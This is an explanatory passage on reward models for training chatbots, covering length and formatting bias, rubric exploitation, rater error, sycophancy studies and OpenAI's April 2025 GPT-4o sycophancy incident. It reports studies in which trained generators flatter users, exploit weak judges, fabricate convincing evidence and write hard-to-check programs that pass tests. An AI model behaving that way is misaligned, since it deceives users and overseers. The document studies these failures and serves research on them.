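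Two experts also compared 50 pairs of replies, each with one reply from a generator trained with the Bayesian model and one from the same generator before training. On average they preferred the trained version 51% of the time and the original 31%, with ties in the rest. This suggests the training helped, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would have done worse, because the experts did not see replies from a generator trained with one. The best-of-n result is more relevant to overoptimisation, but it depends on another gold model.

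### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons by raters can correct an error that every existing reward model shares. Once the generator writes C half the time, raters will see it often, and their choices can train a new reward model to score C lower than A or B, but only if the raters can recognise what is wrong with C.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is:

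$$R = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Over k rounds, refitting adds b·d·log k to the gain. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes gains that shrink with repeated retraining. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the gain would then grow without limit. Refitting also leaves the coefficient *a* unchanged, so in this model it doesn't reduce the random errors that waste part of every gain in score.

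## Surface features the score mistakes for quality

When a rater chooses a reply that is longer, more polite and more accurate than the other, the label doesn't record which of these differences led to the choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026) warn in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a reward model may therefore learn to favor long or polite replies instead of good ones.

Suppose raters choose purely by substance, and the longer reply has more substance in 65% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only length would minimize its average loss by scoring the longer reply ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points higher. That loss would be 0.65, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

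Real reward models can also detect some differences in substance. Suppose a model identifies the better content in half the pairs but can't in the rest. If it chooses at random in the rest, it is right 75% of the time overall. If it instead chooses the longer reply, which is right in 65% of those pairs, its overall accuracy rises to 82.5%. Held-out pairs from the same raters follow the same pattern, so the shortcut counts as an improvement on an accuracy test.

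Length is a poor sign of quality when a reply is longer without saying more. Given a reply and a padded copy, the reward model still predicts that 65% of people would choose the padded one. Under the exact solution for steering with β = 0.1, that margin multiplies the generator's odds of writing the padded version instead of the original by about 490.

### Easy pairs, familiar chatbots and late recruits

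Verhoeven and colleagues investigated which cues reward models pick up by comparing their predictions for pairs they had trained on with their predictions for pairs they had not. They trained 25 small reward models on overlapping parts of PRISM and another 25 on the English part of Community Alignment. Each person's choices were in the training data of 20 models and absent from the other five. For every pair, the researchers calculated:

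$$\text{memorisation} = \text{average } P(\text{rater's choice}) \text{ when seen} - \text{average } P(\text{rater's choice}) \text{ when unseen}$$

If the models give the rater's choice a probability of 0.90 after training on the pair and 0.45 without it, memorisation is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. A value near zero means that the models predict the choice about as well when trained only on other people's choices, though that prediction may be good or no better than chance.

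The researchers then described each reply with 84 measurements, such as its length, emotional tone and whether it refused the request, and added what the datasets record about raters and chatbots. A small neural network used all this information to predict the results, and its predictions explained 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment.

The models mostly memorised easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one reply. An ideal reward model would get those right from general rules and memorise only difficult exceptions. But scoring the preferred reply further above the other always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, even when the model already orders the pair correctly. For PRISM, the researchers had also added a term to the loss to widen this gap for strong preferences, which probably contributed. But they found the same pattern for Community Alignment,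 where they used no such term.

In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which of 21 chatbots had written each reply. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, so they must have recognised their styles. They agreed with the raters on which chatbot was better in about nine in ten pairs of chatbots. Favouring a good chatbot's style is reasonable, but it fails when a weaker chatbot gives the better answer, and the reward models had to memorise those cases. Style also helps little in steering, where a single generator writes all the replies.

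One language model wrote every reply in Community Alignment, so this cue was missing. There the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. The clearest difference between these people and other raters was that almost all of them had joined in the second wave of recruitment. Their English and choice of topics were not noticeably different. The reward models seem to have learned something particular to that group from its prompts and choices, though the study does not establish what.

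On new pairs, the models relied on simple rules, favoring longer, more complex replies that did what the user asked. They had to memorize cases where a rater preferred a short reply or a refusal. In PRISM, when models got a pair right only after training on it, the preferred reply was often very short, sometimes a single word.

These results are associations, and with only five models per unseen pair the estimates are noisy. The researchers also trained for three passes over the data, past the point of best held-out accuracy, so a developer who trains for one pass should see less memorisation. In a smaller check, reward models with 3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion gave similar results, memorising slightly more and doing little better on unseen pairs.

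### Length, lists and jargon

Researchers noticed early that training a generator against a reward model makes its replies longer, but they mostly blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced much of the effect to the reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter generators with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; Stack Exchange, where users' votes supplied the labels for answers to technical questions; and RLCD, where software produced both the dialogues and the labels.

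To separate length from everything else, they grouped replies into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target length}} - 1\right|$$

With a target of 156 tokens, a reply of 117 tokens gets 0.75, whatever it says.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
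|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after steering, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the unsteered generator, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the unsteered generator, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Language models judged these contests and may have favored long replies themselves, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues had the unsteered generator write eight replies and kept the longest, those replies won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though they were longer than replies from the generator trained with the formula. They suggest that the KL penalty kept the trained generator from rambling and repeating itself, so it had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. In this experiment, the reward models added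 little to a crude length rule. The reward models were small and the datasets are old, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models were all biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for such formatting.

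Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five features separately: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a reply to add one feature, then rewrite it again without that feature, so that both versions were rewrites. They tested four reward models on 100 such pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge every pair.

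The reward models scored the version with the list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists nearly as much, so the models' rankings seldom differed from theirs on structure. For jargon and vagueness, however, the rankings differed from the majority human preference more than half the time. Across all five features, they differed in 39.4% of cases. Some of this difference must be noise, because the two versions were meant to be equally good and people had little basis for choosing between them.

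The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train these reward models. When only one reply had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the invented example. When only one reply used jargon, they had chosen it just 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Training had apparently turned modest patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

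### The same reply in other words

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to an existing benchmark, designed not to affect which reply was better. These included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and instructions to ignore part of the text. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, including three that were language models asked to pick a reply.

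In the benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so its original score had partly reflected its ability to recognise the format.

Ordinary paraphrasing lowered accuracy less. For a standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, the drop was 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of conversation, compared with an average of 9 to 21 points across all the changes.

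*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for the rewordings most likely to mislead a given reward model. Its method finds the words that most affect the score, has GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the preference reverses. The researchers kept only successful reversals, so their results show that such rewordings exist but not how common they are. Such rewordings are still a concern when a reward model is used to steer a generator, since training the generator is also a search for text that scores well.

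In another test, they added a sentence to the worse reply calling it helpful and safe, and a sentence to the better reply warning that it might be harmful or misleading. This also reversed preferences, although a person might reasonably distrust a reply that contains such a warning.

The researchers partly repaired the scores without retraining the reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the hidden vector into many features with only a few of them active at once, and learned a correction from those features. In two Skywork reward models, this correction restored the right order for 81% and 95% of the harmlessness pairs with added sentences. It restored only 21% and 33% of the pairs with paraphrases, which can change any word, whereas the added sentences resemble one another.

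### Freedom or love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built on, so not all of its biases come from the preference data. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One that the same developer built on Meta's Llama, using the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

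The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. In tests using word lists validated by psychologists, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships lower. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

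The language models these reward models were built on differed in the same way, even before any fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues showed this by computing DPO's implicit scores with Gemma as the reference model and Llama treated as its tuned version. After they reduced the weight of words that neither model was likely to use, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked last except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes they tried.

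They also trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The difference narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove it. That amount did not remove the difference between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on the other two. The difference also remained in a pair of existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's abilities.

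We would expect this when comparisons rarely bear on a question, because training then does little to move the network away from its starting point. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the study did not train chatbots on these scores. But a developer with a small, narrow dataset should assume that the choice of language model will determine some of the reward model's preferences.

### Correcting the data

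Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce length bias by balancing the training pairs so that longer replies lose as often as they win. They also tried adding artificial pairs. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, with the correlation between score and length in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced pairs | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
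| Added artificial pairs | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on two datasets but left the WebGPT model barely better than guessing. Some of the lost accuracy had come from the length shortcut, since the preferred replies in the test pairs still tended to be longer. The artificial pairs roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by a third on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy.

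Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a length penalty from its score during steering. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, replies on the RLCD dataset shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but lost to replies from ordinary steering 56% of the time. On the other datasets, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward at all.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports a training method, PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of the same name), that brings the correlation of scores with length, tone and sycophancy close to zero. Generators trained with it beat those trained with an ordinary reward model. However, zero correlation is not always the right aim, because some questions need long, detailed answers.

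Counterfactual pairs, which differ in one chosen feature, are more selective. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, such as jargon, added it to the losing reply, and kept the original winner as the preferred reply. Training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

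After the correction, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new training pairs always put the feature in the losing reply, so the models learned to score it lower everywhere. They had already scored lists about as favorably as people did and flattery less favorably, so the correction pushed them too far. Developers should therefore measure what people prefer before deciding that a feature needs correcting.

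Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited replies only to decide how much each original pair should count. During training, software compares the margin for a pair with the margin after simple edits to the preferred reply's formatting, wordiness or tone. The pair's weight in the loss is:

$$\text{weight} = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

Here s is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. A pair whose margin hardly changes keeps nearly its full weight, and one whose margin depends on presentation can lose up to 90% of it.

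This raised accuracy on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface cues are a poor guide, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model only rose from below chance to chance. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's score to 38.5%, because an untrained reward model has not yet formed the shortcuts that the edits are meant to reveal.

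To make scores less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues penalised their reward model for giving a reply and its paraphrase different scores. On ordinary chat, their 28 changes then lowered accuracy by 7.9 points instead of 15.3. The improvement extended to changes other than paraphrasing, but accuracy on the original chat pairs fell by 3.1 points.

### Judges that explain their choice

Some judges, including some that Raychev and colleagues tested, write a critique of two replies before naming the better one. Developers often train these judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their verdict matches the rater's. The model can use the critique to check facts and compare arguments, and people can inspect it.

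A correct verdict doesn't show that the critique was sound, because a judge with two options can guess right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with the reasons HelpSteer3's raters had written. For many leading judges, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and for one 7-billion-parameter judge, 44% did. In one example about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both answers factually correct and chose the better-organised one. The human reviewer had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors. A judge rewarded for that verdict learns to favour organisation, just as an ordinary reward model might.

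The researchers therefore rewarded the reasons as well. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right one earns 1, and a right one whose main points match the human critique closely enough earns a bonus. Two judges trained this way predicted raters' choices better than judges trained on verdicts alone. Human critiques are expensive to collect, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for pairs without one, with similar results.

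The bonus gives a judge no credit for noticing a real error that the rater missed. The researchers also used only 49 hand-labeled examples to choose their method of matching critiques.

Language-model judges can also strongly favor surface features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 picked the more flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

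### Rubrics and the missing criterion

To build a rubric for a judge to apply, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write criteria for each prompt with the help of a reference answer. It sorts them into essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras such as brevity, and pitfalls, which are common mistakes. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

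$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Readers can see why a reply got its score, and length and formatting raise the score only if a criterion requires them.

Adding up the criteria can still give misleading scores. Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric gives 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist, 1 for suggesting an alternative and 1 for being brief. A reply that gives only the warning earns 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5. A reply that leaves out the warning but meets every other criterion gets the same score, even though the warning is meant to be essential. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the weighted sum as a weak point and groups criteria that a reply must meet jointly.

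Scores can also mislead when the judge checks replies poorly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained generators on medical and scientific questions with one judge and evaluated them with three others. When the training judge was weak, much of the gain disappeared under the stronger judges. The weak judge gave full credit to replies that met only part of a criterion, counted things that replies only implied, and accepted material on roughly the right topic. The generator exploited these errors more as training went on.

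A stronger judge reduced the problem but could not detect faults that the rubric did not cover. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained generator, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained generator's replies were more complete and contained more of the rubric's items, but they were less accurate, concise and relevant. It is easier to write a criterion for something a reply should contain than for every false or pointless thing it might add. A generator can then score higher by adding material, which brings back the bias towards length.

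Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, scoring all the replies to a prompt on the same remaining ones, so that the generator cannot tailor its replies to a fixed list.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed rules wherever a program can check a criterion and leaves the rest to a language model, which sees only the material it needs. It handles serious faults such as repetitive text separately.
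- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives judges known biases to study how generators come to exploit them, and offers a tool that looks for signs of this in the replies written during training.

Rules are the most reliable of these checks, but they cover the least of what people value. A program can count words or confirm that a reply is in the right language, but it cannot tell whether an apology sounds sincere. Dropping criteria at random does not add any that nobody wrote. The penalties that Baldo and colleagues added during training do address missing criteria, but only after a fault has appeared.

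## When raters are mistaken or disagree

A reward model can predict its raters' choices correctly and still steer a chatbot toward bad replies. If 60% of raters choose a reply with an invented fact over a duller, accurate one, a well-fitted model scores the inaccurate reply ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher.

Pooling many raters does not cancel out mistakes that most of them share, but it helps with careless mistakes, which go in both directions and partly cancel out. In a check of about 320 pairs, Bai and colleagues agreed slightly more often with their largest reward model than with the workers whose choices had trained it.

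### Dead links and honest ignorance

The workers made this kind of mistake when they preferred replies with dead links. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful", and a dead link is an easy lie to detect because checking it takes one click.

The workers' preference for polished answers may also explain the reward model's three confident errors, in which it scored misleading answers above admissions of ignorance. But those replies were out of distribution, so the errors could also come from poor fitting. The dead links are clearer evidence of rater error because the workers made those choices themselves.

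The workers' judgements still improved honesty somewhat. Steering made the larger generators more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But Bai and colleagues thought other techniques might improve honesty more than human feedback does, since many sources of truth do not depend on anyone's judgement.

### Telling users they are right

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. The chatbots' accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

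To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the features with the strongest effect, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

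Sharma and colleagues then took the reward model used to train Claude 2 and tested it on 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

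The test was deliberately hard, since each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. When people compared the sycophantic replies with corrections that included explanations, they usually chose the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to welcome agreement, but they also had no internet access, and some of the false replies convinced them.

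Steering the generator with this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 draws made the generator less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the generator became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise arguments that the user liked. The generator was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons cannot be the only cause.

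A later study from Meta weakens the idea that raters generally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They had a language model grade how far replies agreed with users' claims and whether each claim deserved agreement. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

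| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. In many cases the preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was appropriate. The last row shows a serious exception, in which Chatbot Arena's voters often favored replies that endorsed a bad moral judgement. Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the opposite, so the choice of raters and instructions seems to matter. Even where agreement was appropriate, a reward model trained on these preferences could learn to reward agreement regardless of whether the claim is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any reward models on the data, so they could not test this.

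Replacing raters with a language model and a rubric can also reward sycophancy. In one experiment, researchers had Claude write rubrics for 20 values they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, small generators trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for generators trained to show the opposite values. Some randomly chosen values increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so a developer has to read each rubric to check whether it rewards sycophancy.

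### Wrong answers that persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether steering makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a generator with 7 billion parameters answered a two-choice question about a long text and argued for its answer. People could consult the text and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a generator wrote a program, and computing and engineering students had ten minutes to test it.

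The researchers guided the question-answering generator with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the students' habit of running a few simple tests.

| | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before steering | Wrong answers approved after steering |
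|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The steered question-answering generator made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The steered programming generator wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the generators improved and misled people much less often.

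Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the reward models never received the text that the questions were about, so these models could not score answers for correctness. The generator received only the first few hundred tokens of the text, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the generator could not learn to answer correctly. Some of the programming problems were also cut short.

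When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two cases. Wen and colleagues defended their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique that includes their reply. They argued that real raters cannot check long reference texts in the time available, and that many developers cut inputs short to save computation.

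The criticism changes the likely explanation for why people in the original study approved more wrong answers, but not the finding itself. The experiment is good evidence about the effects of steering a generator with a reward model that cannot check the facts, but weak evidence that ordinary training teaches generators to mislead people when the facts are available.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

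OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several adjustments that had looked beneficial separately, including changes to the use of memory, newer data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

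The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest reply scores 2.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 1.5 on both. If user ratings have a weight of 0.25, the honest reply wins by 2.125 to 1.875. Raising the weight to 1 makes the flattering reply win by 3.0 to 2.5, even though the scores are just as accurate as before.

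OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial could not be an independent check because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged.

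By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company later said it would treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up data are a likely cause but probably not the only one.

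### Sixty per cent against forty

Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Suppose 60% of people find short answers better by 1 point, and 40% find long answers better by 5 points. Long answers are better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points per person. But if everyone chooses what they prefer, short answers win 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the comparisons scores them 0.41 points higher, however strongly the second group prefers long answers.

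Steering can make the dialogue system give the answer this majority prefers almost every time, just as it amplifies a slight preference between two words. Two users in five would then nearly always get the kind of answer they strongly dislike.

Inconsistent choices can reveal how strongly people prefer an answer. If each person's own choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, people in the first group would pick the short answer only 73% of the time, while those in the second would pick the long one more than 99% of the time. Short answers would then win 44% of comparisons, and the score would correctly favor long ones. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) relies on this randomness to reach less pessimistic conclusions than theories that assume people always choose their favorite. In practice, people can also be very consistent about trivial differences, so developers can't rely on consistency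 to measure how strong a preference is.

### The score as an election

With more than two kinds of reply, the score may not even follow the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had or which qualities they were thinking about.

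They proved that the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. For a reward model, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the model can give any reply any score, and that every pair of replies is compared equally often.

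Suppose the earlier prompt also has a rambling reply. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank the replies short, long, rambling, and the other 40% rank them long, rambling, short.

| | Chosen over short | Chosen over long | Chosen over rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although 60% of people still prefer the short reply to the long one, the long reply now has the higher average because it beats the rambling one every time. The best-fitting scores put the long reply about 0.3 points above the short one, which predicts that only 42% of people would choose the short one. Adding the rambling reply reversed the order of the other two, even though nobody ranks it first. The reversal favors the minority here, but a different third reply could have favored the majority.

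Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the rambling reply better than the long one, the long reply's average would fall to 40%, and their favourite would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed defence, the Median-of-MLEs, which is designed to leave raters little to gain from misreporting. Paid workers who never use the finished chatbot have little reason to misreport, but an organised group of users might.

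Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a few seconds and may keep others from learning how they could afford college.

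If hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to every reply's value, the Borda count usually ranks replies in the same order as their average value to users. But the researchers proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't reveal which reply has the highest average value. It also isn't obvious that the reply with the highest average should always win, since that rule would give the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

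### When users say what they want

Some disagreement is easier to handle when users state their preferences in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow these preferences. Language models wrote four replies to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote a separate prompt to suit each reply, so that only one of the four replies is right for each prompt. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

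The best of 24 reward models picked the right reply from four only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When choosing between two replies, the best was right 69.97% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the right reply from four in 39% of cases, and a DPO-trained generator of the same size and family did so in 31%.

The prompt contains the information that determines the right choice, so hidden context cannot explain these failures. They suggest that current reward models rely heavily on a general standard for good replies, even when the user has asked for something else. The benchmark does not test cases where users leave their preferences unstated, which are presumably harder.

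### A reward model for each user

Another response to disagreement is to learn each person's preferences instead of one score for everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. A doctor and a patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and someone with minority preferences on length, formality and technical detail gets responses that fit poorly on all three.

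One method splits the score into a part that everyone shares and a part for each user u:

$$r_u(\text{reply}) = r_{\text{shared}}(\text{reply}) + r_{\text{personal},u}(\text{reply})$$

In the earlier example, the shared part could score accuracy, and the personal part could add points for short answers or for long ones. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and classification tasks. These gains come from several ways of adapting a language model, so they don't show how well a personal reward model would steer a chatbot.

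The first obstacle is that each person provides too little data. Even the PRISM dataset, built to study individual differences, yields only about 41 preference pairs per person. The small reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were barely better than chance with fewer than 2,000 pairs. Training a personal model therefore also requires data from people with similar tastes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* points out that even this is impossible if the data do not identify users and each may have made only one comparison. Keeping a history for every user would help, but a record of which replies someone liked could reveal their health, politics or religion.

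Flattery is a more serious objection to personal reward models. Sharma and colleagues used raters who did not hold the misconceptions in question, but such a model learns from the person who does. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic replies as better, were more willing to use sycophantic models again and considered those models less biased. A reward model fitted to those users' ratings would learn to reward flattery.

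Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect without personal training or a personal reward model. They prompted 14 language models with a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user written to invite sycophancy. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so the models seem to have adjusted to the specific user. A reward based on the user's approval could strengthen this tendency.

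Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could also trap people in their existing opinions or help a system manipulate them, and proposes limits that apply to every user. This approach is sensible for length, tone and technical detail, but elsewhere it is harder to separate personal preferences from shared standards. For instance, she treats a preference for confident assertions as a legitimate difference between users, but whether a chatbot should sound confident also depends on how likely it is to be right, so that judgement belongs in the shared part of the score.

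### Better-equipped raters

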